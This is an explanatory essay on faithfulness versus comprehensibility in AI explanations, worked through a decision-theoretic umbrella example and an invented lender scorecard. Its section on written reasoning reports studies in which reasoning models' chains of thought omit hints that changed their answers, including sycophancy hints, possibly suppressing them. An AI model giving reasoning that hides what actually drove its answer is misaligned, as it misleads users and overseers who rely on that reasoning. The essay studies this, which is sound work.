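# The trade-off between faithfulness and comprehensibility in AI explanations, and how decision theory can model it

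## Models, explanations and expected utility

An AI model is a computer system that turns an input into an output. For example, it might turn a loan application into an approval or a refusal, or a question into a paragraph of text. Its behaviour depends on internal numbers that an automatic training process has fitted to data. A large model can have billions of these numbers, and reading them does not show why a particular applicant was refused. An explanation is anything shown to a person to help them understand a model or one of its outputs.

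An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents what the model does or how it does it, and comprehensible if a given reader can understand it and use it correctly. Often an explanation cannot be fully both. A printout of every number inside a large model would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it. The explanation "we refuse people with bad credit" is easy to follow but may be wrong about many applicants. People who design explanations therefore have to decide how much of one quality to give up for the other. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, can be used to state that problem exactly.

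### What explanations are for, and what they look like

Rudin (2018) says in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people want an explanation mainly because the decision has high stakes or because they need to find out what is wrong with the model. Lending decisions often have high stakes. In 2019 a woman complained that Apple's credit card business had refused to raise her credit limit while offering her husband a limit 20 times hers. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, the company's representatives reportedly answered, "I don't know why, but I swear we're not discriminating." In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to be able to explain why they have denied credit. European data protection law gives people a right to contest automated decisions about them.

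Staff at financial firms want explanations too, since they have to defend a model's outputs to clients and supervisors. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed twenty finance professionals for *Trade-offs in Financial AI* and found that they treated accuracy and legal compliance as preconditions for using a system. If a system met both, how easy it was to understand affected whether they trusted and used it.

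The troubleshooting case is simpler. An image classifier can learn to label pictures as horses by detecting a copyright tag that happens to appear on them, without learning anything about horses, and its developers will want to know that before they rely on it.

Explanations take several forms, and *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) lists most of them. Feature scores, such as those from the widely used tools SHAP and LIME, give each input a number for how far it pushed the output up or down. A rule states a condition under which the model gives a certain output, such as refusal after a missed payment. A surrogate is a simpler model built to imitate the original and shown in its place. Examples set the case beside a similar one with the same output, or beside a similar one with a different output so that the reader can see what would have changed the result.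 Internal features are patterns of activity inside a neural network that researchers have matched to recognisable concepts, sometimes together with the circuits that connect them. Written reasoning is prose, usually from a language model, that gives grounds for an output. Evite and colleagues warn that it can be plausible, meaning convincing to the reader, without being faithful.

These kinds of explanation overlap. LIME gets its feature scores by fitting a small surrogate model around the single case being explained, and a rule that gives an answer for every possible input is also a surrogate.

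### The dispute over accurate and opaque models

A better-known debate is whether an accurate model has to be opaque, meaning too complicated for people to follow directly. Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, state this precisely as the claim that, for some real-world tasks, increasing a model's performance necessarily decreases its explainability, and vice versa. The claim is plausible because the models behind the breakthroughs in image recognition and language are very large, they spread what they have learned over many internal numbers, and their inputs interact in complicated ways. A short decision tree uses explicit conditions but usually performs much worse on those tasks.

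Rudin calls it a myth that the trade-off is necessary. Her argument is strongest for structured data, meaning tables whose columns stand for something natural such as age or income. She reports little difference between complex and simple models on such data once the analyst has prepared it properly. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors, but a model with three rules about age and past crimes is about as accurate. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the competing algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the results improved accuracy more, because the researchers could spot errors in the data and correct them.

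Broader comparisons partly support her. The INSEAD researchers compared transparent and opaque models on nearly 100 benchmark datasets and found that a transparent model was no less accurate in almost 70% of them, but less accurate in the rest. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measured the gap on classification tasks by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one (guessing gives 0.5). Their opaque models averaged 0.917, and a transparent model that adds up the separate effects of the inputs scored slightly lower, at 0.900.

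Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, ran sixteen transparent methods on 216 datasets and concluded that modern transparent methods can be competitive in accuracy. Because the benchmark included no opaque models, it is only indirect evidence about the gap between the two kinds. It is better evidence that transparency can require more computing time. An algorithm that searches for the smallest good decision tree took roughly a hundred times as long to train as an ordinary decision-tree algorithm.

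Crook and colleagues reply that results on tabular data do not carry over to images and language. Researchers spent decades designing features by hand for those tasks without reaching adequate performance, and neural networks that learned their own features then did better. This history makes it doubtful that an equally good simple model always exists. The evidence suggests that the trade-off is slight or absent for many tables and real for some richer kinds of data, though *Improving Explanations* (2026) still describes its existence as contentious. The disagreement persists partly because researchers have no agreed measure of interpretability.

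All of this concerns how well a model predicts the world, such as whether the applicants a lender turns down would really have defaulted. The trade-off between faithfulness and comprehensibility instead concerns how well an explanation matches the model. Suppose a badly trained model refuses everyone who owns a cat. The explanation "this model refuses cat owners" is faithful, even though the model is worthless. An explanation based on debt would predict defaults better but misdescribe the model.

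Selbæk and Hammer measure the two relations separately. They turn each explanation into a predictor by adding up the effects it assigns to the inputs, then score that predictor against both the model's output and the real outcome. Predictors built from SHAP scores reproduced about 80% of the variation in the models' outputs, which is a measure of faithfulness. Against the real outcomes, they reached an AUC of 0.895 on the classification tasks. A high score on one measure does not guarantee a high score on the other.

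Another of Rudin's arguments does concern faithfulness. If an explanation matched an opaque model completely, she reasons, it would be equal to the model and nobody would need the original. Any simplification must therefore differ from the model somewhere. Crook and colleagues accept that this worry may hold for methods that look only at a model's inputs and outputs, but they think she underrates methods that examine its internals.

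### Decision theory in one everyday choice

How much mismatch is worth accepting depends on what the reader will do with the explanation. Decision theory has a standard vocabulary for describing such choices, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces most of it with an example. Someone about to take a long walk must decide whether to bring an umbrella. The two actions are taking it and leaving it. The two states of the world, which the walker does not control, are rain and no rain. Each pairing of an action with a state leads to an outcome, and each outcome has a utility, a number for how much the walker prefers it. The walker puts the probability of rain at 0.6.

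| Action | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 | 5 |
| Leave the umbrella | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 | 4 |

The expected utility of an action is the average of its utilities over the possible states, weighted by their probabilities. With p(s) for the probability of state s and u(a, s) for the utility of action a in that state, the formula is

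EU(a) = Σ p(s) × u(a, s),

where the sum runs over all the states. Leaving the umbrella gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Taking it gives 5 whatever the weather. Expected utility theory recommends the action with the higher figure, so the walker should take the umbrella.

The size of the utilities matters as well as their order. Suppose the walker minds getting wet less, and the utilities become 2 for getting wet, 4 for carrying the umbrella and 8 for staying dry without it. The outcomes are still ranked the same way, but leaving the umbrella now gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so leaving it becomes the better choice. Applying the theory therefore requires saying how much better one outcome is than another, which is much harder than ranking them.

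A signal is whatever information the decision-maker sees before acting. To extend the umbrella example (with the first set of utilities), suppose the walker checks a forecast, and that over 100 such days the record looks like this:

| Forecast | Days | Days with rain | Probability of rain given the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 40 | 12 | 0.3 |
| Wet | 60 | 48 | 0.8 |

Before seeing the forecast, the walker knows only that 60 days in 100 are rainy, which gives a prior probability of rain of 0.6. A dry forecast lowers this to a posterior probability of 0.3, and the expected utility of leaving the umbrella rises to 0.7 × 10 = 7, more than the 5 from taking it. After a wet forecast, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of only 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the walker should take it. The forecast is useful because it can change what the walker does. Its value of information is the amount by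 which it raises the expected utility of the best available action.

In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that researchers should judge a participant's choice by its expected utility given the information available, rather than by its outcome. They use the example of a forecast and an umbrella. A walker who leaves the umbrella at home after a dry forecast has made the right choice, even if it then rains.

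That is possible only if the researchers have specified a full decision problem, which consists of the actions, the states, a utility for each action in each state, and the probabilities that link what the participant sees to the state. They must also have told the participant enough about the problem to work out the best choice. Hullman and colleagues checked 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that drew conclusions about flaws in human judgment, and only 10 met that standard in even one experimental condition. In the rest, a participant who seemed to decide badly may have been solving a different problem from the one the researchers had in mind.

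Explanations fit into this scheme as signals. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a physician decides whether to order a biopsy, and the state is whether the patient has the disease. A biopsy has a utility of 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is absent, while not ordering one has a fixed utility in between. The expected utility of the biopsy therefore equals the probability of disease, so if the fixed utility is 0.5, the physician should order the biopsy when that probability is above one half. The signal consists of the patient's scan, a model's risk score, and an explanation of the score. Guo and colleagues argue that any use of an explanation fits this form as long as some definable fact about the world matters to the decision and the decision-maker is uncertain about it at the time.

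### A lender's model and three explanations of it

A small invented example shows how to put numbers on faithfulness and comprehensibility. Suppose a lender's model checks each application for five warning signs. A missed payment counts for 3 points, high debt for 2, a recent job change for 2, and two minor signs for 1 point each. The lender refuses anyone with 5 points or more and approves everyone else. Real lenders use similar systems. Evite and colleagues note that linear scorecards remain common in regulated credit because they are easy to audit.

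Each of the five signs is either present or absent, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible applicants. Each sign has a one-half chance of being present, independently of the others, so all 32 are equally likely and we can find probabilities by counting applicants. (Among real applicants the signs are not so independent, since people with high debts probably miss more payments.) The model refuses exactly 16 of the 32, because every applicant has an opposite, who has exactly the signs the first one lacks. The points of the two add up to 9, so one has at least 5 and the other has at most 4, and the model refuses only the one with at least 5.

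The lender is considering three explanations:

- The one-sign rule: the model refuses after a missed payment, and otherwise approves.
- The two-of-three rule: the model refuses when any two of the three largest signs (missed payment, high debt, job change) are present, and otherwise approves.
- The full points table: all five signs with their points, and the threshold of 5.

Both short rules are surrogates, because each gives an answer for every applicant and can stand in for the model. A rule's fidelity, the measurable part of faithfulness, is the share of the 32 cases in which its answer matches the model's. The matches are easiest to count when the applicants are grouped by the three largest signs. This gives eight groups of four people who differ only in the minor signs, which add 0, 1, 1 or 2 points.

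| Largest signs present | Points before minor signs | Refusals by the model (of 4) | Matches, one-sign rule | Matches, two-of-three rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| High debt | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Job change | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| High debt, job change | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Missed payment | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Missed payment, high debt | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Missed payment, job change | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
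| All three | 7 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | | 16 | 26 | 30 |

The one-sign rule matches the model in 26 of 32 cases, or 81.25%. Three of its six errors involve people with a missed payment and at most one minor sign. They have 3 or 4 points and the model approves their loans, but the rule predicts a refusal. The other three errors involve people with no missed payment but with high debt, a job change and at least one minor sign. The rule predicts approval, but the model rejects them.

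The two-of-three rule matches in 30 of 32 cases, or 93.75%. It is wrong about the applicant with a missed payment and both minor signs, who has 5 points and gets a refusal. It is also wrong about the applicant with only high debt and a job change, who has 4 points and gets a loan.

The full points table matches in all 32 cases because it is the model, written out. Nobody could give a customer the equivalent table for a network with billions of internal numbers, so this example, with its tiny model, favors complete explanations more than most real cases would. The example also contains no facts about who would have repaid, so every count in the table would be the same whether the points were an excellent guide to default or a useless one.

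How comprehensible an explanation is depends on who reads it. This example has three readers: an auditor who checks lending rules for a living, a customer with time to read, and a customer in a hurry. The figures below give each reader's assumed chance of understanding each explanation. They were chosen to make the calculations easy and do not come from any experiment.

| Explanation | Fidelity | Auditor | Customer | Hurried customer |
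|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sign rule | 81.25% | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Two-of-three rule | 93.75% | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Full points table | 100% | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Moving from the one-sign rule to the full points table increases fidelity by 18.75 percentage points, regardless of the reader. It reduces the chance that the reader understands the explanation by 5 percentage points for the auditor, 55 for the customer and 85 for the customer in a hurry.

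## What makes an explanation faithful

The fidelity figures in the lender example measure only part of faithfulness. An explanation can match a model at three depths. It can match the model's outputs on a particular set of cases, match them when someone changes the inputs, and describe the internal causes of those outputs.

### Outputs, changed inputs and internal causes

A rule's fidelity depends on the cases used to measure it. The one-sign rule (refuse after a missed payment) matches the model on 26 of the 32 possible applicants, or 81.25%. Suppose the lender tests the rule on its past applicants, all of whom had either both a missed payment and high debt, or neither. The model refused everyone with both, because they have at least 5 points, and approved everyone with neither, because they have at most 4. On these records the one-sign rule has a fidelity of 100%. So does a rule that refuses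 anyone with high debt, although that rule matches the model on only 22 of the 32 possible applicants.

Changing the inputs shows where both rules fail. An applicant with a missed payment, high debt and no other signs has 5 points and is refused a loan. Without the debt, this person would have 3 points and get the loan, but the missed-payment rule still predicts a refusal. Without the missed payment, the person would have 2 points and get the loan, but the debt rule still predicts a refusal. A customer who wants to know what to fix before applying again is asking about such changes, and a rule with a perfect score on past cases can still give the wrong answer.

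*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a version of this test for systems that process language. Researchers erase the words that an explanation marks as most relevant and expect the output to change, or erase the words it marks as least relevant and expect the output to stay the same.

An explanation can match a system's decisions on every possible input without describing how the system makes them. For example, a second lender's software might check first for a missed payment instead of adding up points. If there is one, it refuses anyone who also has high debt, a job change or both minor signs. If there is none, it refuses only people who have high debt, a job change and at least one minor sign. It refuses the same 16 applicants as the points system and approves the same 16. The full points table therefore has a fidelity of 100% for both lenders,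 but it describes only how the first one decides.

A customer has no reason to care how the two lenders' software differs, because whatever would have changed the result at one lender would also have changed it at the other. The difference matters to an engineer, who can make the points system stricter by lowering its threshold from 5 to 4 but can't do the same with the second lender's software, which has no threshold.

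Much of the research on faithfulness has assumed that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process, which would rule such cases out. Jacovi and Goldberg formulate this assumption to show what existing tests take for granted, and they leave the question of whether it is true to later work. If it were true, perfect fidelity would be enough for faithfulness, but the two lenders are a counterexample to the assumption.

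They also argue that researchers should stop treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property, since every simplified explanation is wrong for some input. They propose asking how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. The two-of-three rule (refuse when any two of the three largest signs are present), for example, is more faithful in some regions than in others. It makes no errors in six of the eight groups of applicants and one error in each of the other two, so the lender could safely give it to most customers and add a warning for the rest.

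### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

Jacovi and Goldberg showed how often researchers confused an explanation's faithfulness with its plausibility (how convincing it seems), and they insisted on measuring the two separately. They credited earlier authors with the distinction and traced the phrase "faithful interpretability" back to 1985. One of their examples is a system with an extra component that learns from justifications written by people and writes one for each output. The component is rewarded in training for sounding like a person giving reasons, but nothing in that training makes its justifications reflect how the model reached the output.

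Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) consider a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will act on it with confidence.

Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) show in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* that an explanation can stop being faithful without becoming any less convincing. Suppose an explanation describes system A accurately and convinces its reader. If system B, which decides in a different way, replaces A and the explanation stays word for word the same, the reader will be just as convinced, since nothing they see has changed, but the explanation will no longer describe how the system decides. For example, a letter reading "your warning signs added up to 5 points, which is our limit" would convince customers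 of either of the two lenders equally well, but it would be false coming from the second lender, whose software does not count points.

Asking people how good an explanation seems therefore cannot measure its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg add that people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also reject users' success at a task as evidence of faithfulness, since an unfaithful explanation can help people perform better.

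### The objection that surrogates only rationalise

Most explanations of large models come from surrogates, and some critics think that surrogates cannot explain anything. Babic and colleagues wrote in *Science* in 2021 that explanations produced after the fact leave people with "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they know how the model works. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls this the rationalisation objection and reconstructs it as an argument with three premises:

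1. A surrogate does not compute the same function as the original model.
2. A surrogate is imperfectly faithful, because its outputs sometimes differ from the model's.
3. An explanation that computes a different function and is imperfectly faithful probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.

The conclusion is that surrogates do not provide a significant degree of understanding. This is weaker than the critics' own claim that the understanding is fake, since it means only that the understanding is too slight to be useful. Fleisher chose the weaker version because it is easier to defend and, if true, would still be enough reason to reject the method.

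He accepts the first two premises. His main example is LIME, which makes many altered copies of the case it is explaining and collects the model's output for each. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to that case. A neural network does not work by linear formula, so the first premise holds. The second holds because, as Rudin argued, a perfect surrogate would make the original model unnecessary.

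Fleisher rejects the third premise because science has many counterexamples. The ideal gas law treats a gas as particles that take up almost no space and do not attract one another. No such gas exists, but the law still helps students understand how pressure and volume are related in real gases. Biologists explain why vampire bats share food with a model in which the population is infinite and reproduces asexually. The model still shows how a bat that feeds others can do better in the long run, because the others return the favor. Philosophers of science call these deliberate falsehoods idealisations.

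Fleisher describes three features that suggest a falsehood is an idealisation and not just a mistake. The falsehood makes the model simple enough to grasp, signals what makes no difference (for instance by setting a quantity to zero), and focuses attention on one causal pattern by leaving others out. LIME does all three when it greys out most of an image and leaves visible the parts that affected the label. In one well-known case, engineers learned from LIME that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, even though LIME's formula works nothing like the classifier.

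The reply succeeds against the third premise, which is a general claim about anything that works differently and makes some errors. The two-of-three rule does both, and a customer who learns it can still predict 30 of the 32 decisions. But the reply does not show that any particular surrogate is a good idealisation. Fleisher concedes that plain errors can also simplify a model, that LIME and SHAP sometimes pick out different features as most important for the same output, and that people can manipulate some of these methods. He concludes only that a surrogate can in principle provide understanding.

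### Approximate models and their limits

In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Philosophers of science have traditionally required explanations to be true, but he thinks nobody can give a true account of how a large network reached a specific decision. He therefore proposes aiming for understanding, which tolerates some falsehood. For example, a subway map distorts distances and tunnel positions, but it has to show the right lines, stations and intersections to be "true enough" for its purpose, a phrase Páez takes from the philosopher Catherine Elgin.

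Páez requires that a surrogate fit the original model well enough, and that its intended users be able to understand it and know where it breaks down. By that standard, if the lender gives customers the two-of-three rule, it must also tell them that the minor signs sometimes decide the outcome.

In the later paper *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, however, Páez denies that simple surrogates are idealisations of the kinds philosophers usually recognise. Scientists make some idealisations only until they have the computing power to remove them, but removing every simplification from a surrogate would just give back the model it was meant to explain. Other idealisations keep the factors that make a difference and drop the rest. Páez argues that this cannot describe surrogates either, because many different surrogates often fit the same model equally well.

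Two simple rules each match the lender's model on 28 of the 32 applicants. The first refuses anyone with at least three of the five signs. The second refuses anyone who has a missed payment together with high debt or a job change. The first rule gives a minor sign as much weight as a missed payment, while the second gives it none. Fidelity gives no reason to prefer either rule as an account of what affects the model's decisions.

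Páez concludes that the value of a surrogate lies in what people can successfully do with it. This criterion helps to choose between rules with equal fidelity. For example, a customer with a missed payment, a job change and one minor sign has 6 points. The three-sign rule implies that clearing the minor sign would secure the loan, but the customer would still have 5 points and be refused, as the other rule correctly predicts. The three-sign rule gives bad advice because it misdescribes the model, so success in use is not a complete alternative to accuracy. Páez himself requires a surrogate to approximate the model's performance to a reasonable degree.

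Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, also defends approximate explanations, but only for models used in scientific research. Human experts often reconstruct their reasons after deciding, and people trust them anyway because their judgments have proved reliable. Oh argues that approximate explanations can be acceptable on similar terms if researchers state their limits and test them. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a doctor's record of correct diagnoses is a reason to trust her next diagnosis, not her account of how she reached it.

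### Sullivan's test for deceptive explanations

If some false simplifications explain and others mislead, people need a way to tell them apart. *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) contrasts the ideal gas law with a 2021 model of nitrogen pollution from the Dutch health institute. To save computation, the institute modelled nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres, but nitrogen from farms as travelling much farther. The model therefore attributed too much pollution to farms and too little to highways, and it later had to be revised. The gas law also contains falsehoods, so falsehood alone cannot be what is wrong with the pollution model.

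Sullivan's test has four stages. The evaluator first asks what the explanation is for, such as finding a bug or helping a customer overturn a refusal. The second stage asks whether the method of simplifying is justified and suits this purpose, and the third asks whether the result passes measurable rules. Finally, the evaluator checks that the explanation's recipients understand that it is a simplification. Physicists know when the gas law fails, but most loan applicants don't know when a surrogate model does.

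Sullivan considers two main rules for the measurable stage. The map rule requires the explanation to give the same output as the model for every input, which amounts to 100% fidelity. The elimination rule looks at the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant. Deleting any of them from a case must leave the model's decision unchanged. Applied to the lender's three explanations, the rules give these results:

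| Explanation | Applicants passing map (of 32) | Applicants passing elimination (of 32) | Applicants passing both (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sign rule | 26 | 16 | 13 |
| Two-of-three rule | 30 | 28 | 27 |
| Full points table | 32 | 32 | 32 |

The one-sign rule fails elimination for every applicant the model refuses. A missed payment is worth only 3 points, so it leads to a refusal only in combination with signs that the rule ignores. Measuring fidelity alone would miss this, because the rule matches the model's decision for 13 of those 16 people.

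The two-of-three rule fails elimination for four applicants, although it gives the correct answer for three of them. One of those three has high debt, a job change and a single minor sign. The rule correctly predicts that the model will refuse this applicant, but the model refuses only because of the minor sign. An applicant who trusted the rule would try to pay off the debt when clearing the minor sign would have been enough.

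Sullivan suggests that an explanation may have to pass both rules, but even that leaves a gap. The rule that refuses anyone with three of the five signs treats no sign as irrelevant, so it passes elimination automatically, and the errors from its wrong weights show up only under the map rule.

A looser version requires a rule to hold with more than some chosen probability. With a threshold of 90%, the two-of-three rule would pass for map (93.75%) and fail for elimination (87.5%). Sullivan thinks a probable cause may be good enough for an engineer looking for bugs, but a person who was denied a loan may want the actual reason. Whether an explanation is deceptive therefore depends partly on its purpose.

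Sullivan finds that LIME and SHAP often fail by these standards. In one comparison, the best method of this kind agreed with the model only about 85% of the time. In another experiment, researchers made LIME and SHAP hide the feature that mattered most to the model. Sullivan knew of no experiment that had directly tested the elimination rule, so the case that these methods break it is indirect. The standards partly support the critics because they reject many current surrogates, but they do so for specific faults that better surrogates might avoid.

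### Faithfulness to a network's internal steps

None of these tests can distinguish the two lenders, because they use only inputs and outputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a neural network computes internally. They can read and alter its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use this access to define a stricter standard.

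Behavioural faithfulness requires only that an explanation produce the same outputs as the model, while explanatory faithfulness requires that it follow the same steps. An explanation E predicts an intermediate result sᵢ for each layer i of the model, whose activations at that layer are xᵢ. E is explanatorily faithful over a given range of inputs to the extent that sᵢ matches xᵢ at every layer. This definition allows degrees of faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg wanted.

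For an applicant with a missed payment and high debt, the points table predicts a running total of 3 after the first sign and 5 after the second. The first lender's system contains those totals. The second lender's software finds the missed payment, then finds the high debt and refuses the application, without storing a total. The points table is therefore behaviourally faithful to both systems but explanatorily faithful only to the first.

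In a real network, researchers must also establish what an activation stands for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The activation must carry information about some property of the input, such as whether a sentence is a question. The model must use that information, so that removing it makes the model perform worse. Researchers must also be able to make the model mistake a statement for a question by changing the activation to carry the wrong information. The last two conditions require experiments on the network, because an activation can correlate with a property without affecting the output.

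This standard assumes that the network contains something definite for an explanation to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it the ur-explanation, meaning an ideal account of the model's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. They defend this assumption with a version of the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if they were not roughly true. Likewise, if an explanation correctly predicts the activations in layer after layer, and experiments confirm what those activations represent, then its being wrong would be a remarkable coincidence. They conclude that each model has only one ur-explanation.

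The argument is a persuasive reason to believe an explanation that has passed many such tests. An account of the second lender's software in terms of running totals would fail them at once. The argument is less persuasive as a reason to think a network has only one accurate explanation, because two accurate accounts can differ in how much detail they include. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that researchers always interpret a network at a level of precision chosen to suit their goals. They also acknowledge that a network might use concepts no human can understand. A fully faithful explanation of such a network would exist but would be no use to anyone.

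### Whether written reasoning is faithful

Many language models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The text is easy to read and often plausible, so researchers have tried to measure how faithful it is. They usually ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint evidently influenced it, so they check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

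Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six types of hint. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 of the 41,832 runs. The share of those cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than size did. The rate also varied by type of hint, and was only 53.9% for hints that played on sycophancy, the tendency to go along with other people's opinions.

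The result also depends on which text the reader sees. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning that models wrote before answering, but in only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they have recognised, but the final answers may just be summaries that leave things out. Either way, a user who sees only the answer gets a much less faithful explanation. The exact percentages may also depend on how acknowledgments are identified, since Young found in related work that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

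Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test counts incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A short text cannot mention everything that influenced a large network, so it may omit the hint and still describe other real causes. When they ran the hint test on three small models, at least 80% of the reasoning was classed as unfaithful. They then applied other tests to the reasoning that had failed. One replaced the reasoning with three dots to see whether the answer changed, which would show that the reasoning had contributed to it. Another made the model unlearn individual steps. In some models, more than half of the reasoning that had failed the hint test passed one of these other tests.

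They also sampled up to 128 responses per question, reasoning that a hint omitted for lack of space should appear in some of them. When the hint was an opinion attributed to a Stanford professor, the chance that at least one of 16 samples mentioned it rose to nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. This supports their point that a missing hint does not prove the rest of the reasoning false. But leaving out a decisive cause can mislead someone who reads only one response as badly as inventing a cause would. When the hint was in the question's metadata or marked with black squares, extra samples made little difference, so lack of space is a poor explanation for those omissions.

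## Whether comprehensibility depends on the audience

In the lender example, each explanation has one figure for fidelity but three for comprehensibility, one for each reader. Giving separate figures assumes that comprehensibility is always relative to a reader. *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) attributes the same view of machine learning systems to several researchers. The view is natural, but it needs an argument, and there are competing views.

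### The argument for relativity

The argument has three premises:

1. An explanation is comprehensible only if it can produce understanding in someone.
2. Whether it produces understanding depends on the reader's concepts, skill, time and purpose.
3. Readers differ in these respects.

How comprehensible an explanation is depends on both the explanation and the reader.

A comprehensible explanation must surely be able to produce understanding in someone, but that is a very weak requirement. Suppose a mathematician writes a proof that only she can follow. The proof meets the requirement, but calling it comprehensible would mislead every other mathematician. They want to know whether they could follow it themselves, which is a question about particular readers.

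Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith (2020), in *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation*, show that whether an explanation works can depend on what its audience already believes. Mary, Bob and Tom share a house with a hole in the roof. It rains overnight and the floor gets wet. Bob knows about the hole but did not notice the rain. Tom, who has just come back from a trip, noticed the rain but does not know about the hole. To explain the wet floor, Mary tells Bob that it rained and tells Tom about the hole. If she swapped the two explanations, neither would learn why the floor was wet.

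Shvo and colleagues turn this idea into a definition. A statement α explains a fact β to reader i if

[α]ᵢ(Bᵢβ ∧ ¬Bᵢ⊥),

which means that after i has revised their beliefs to take in α, i believes β and does not believe a contradiction. They prove that if two readers hold the same beliefs, and would go on doing so after any series of revisions, then whatever explains a fact to one of them also explains it to the other. On this account, a difference between two readers can come only from what they believe or how they change their minds.

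The housemates example is better evidence about which explanation a reader needs than about which ones a reader can understand. Tom would understand "it rained", but it would not help him because he already knows it. The definition also does not require α to be true. The second lender's software counts no points, but the lender could still satisfy the definition with a false letter about a points limit, provided the customer believed it.

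*Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (Bohlender and Köhl, 2019) supports the premise more directly with an example about skill. A car's navigation system tells the driver to leave the freeway and rejoin it at the next opportunity, and the driver wonders why. The reason is an accident, reported in a traffic message that the system has logged. An engineer could find the message in the log, but the average driver could not. A symbol on the map at the place of the accident would be enough for the driver. Bohlender and Köhl add that a limit on reading time can also determine whether something is explainable.

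Purpose belongs on the list because comprehensibility includes being able to use an explanation correctly, and different purposes require different uses. It is the most doubtful item, since it seems to change what a reader needs to understand rather than whether the reader understands it. A customer who can add up five numbers understands the points table well enough to check a refusal, but an auditor has to understand much more about the table to find out whether it puts some group of applicants at a disadvantage.

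Auditors differ from customers, but people with no obvious difference in expertise can also get very different results from the same kind of explanation. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify graphs, with highlighted regions as explanations. Even when the highlights were entirely correct, only some participants predicted the AI's decisions much better than chance.

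### Complexity and a reader's tolerance for it

The main rival view is that comprehensibility is a property of the explanation itself. A rule with two conditions is simpler than one with ten, and a shallow decision tree is simpler than a deep one. Counting conditions correctly gives the same answer whoever does it, and it doesn't require recruiting readers.

Porcedda (2023), in *Interpretability Is Not Explainability*, gives a formula for the complexity of an "if-then" rule:

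ω = (n / m) × (n − 1),

where n is the number of conditions in the rule and m is the number of different features they test. A rule with one condition has a complexity of 0, the lowest possible. Adding conditions raises the figure, and testing the same feature twice raises it further. For a set of rules, Porcedda allows either the sum or the average.

The lender's explanations can all take this form. The full points table is equivalent to five rules for refusal. Three of them combine a missed payment with high debt, a job change, or both minor signs. The other two each combine high debt, a job change, and one of the minor signs.

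| Explanation | Number of rules | Conditions in each rule | Total complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sign rule | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two-of-three rule | 3 | 2, 2, 2 | 3 |
| Full points table | 5 | 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 | 8 |

The order agrees with common sense. But the figure of 8 applies to the five rules, and the original table conveys the same decisions with five numbers and a threshold. Many people would find it easier to add up the points than to check five combinations. Anyone measuring complexity has to choose one way of writing the explanation, and that choice can matter as much as the content.

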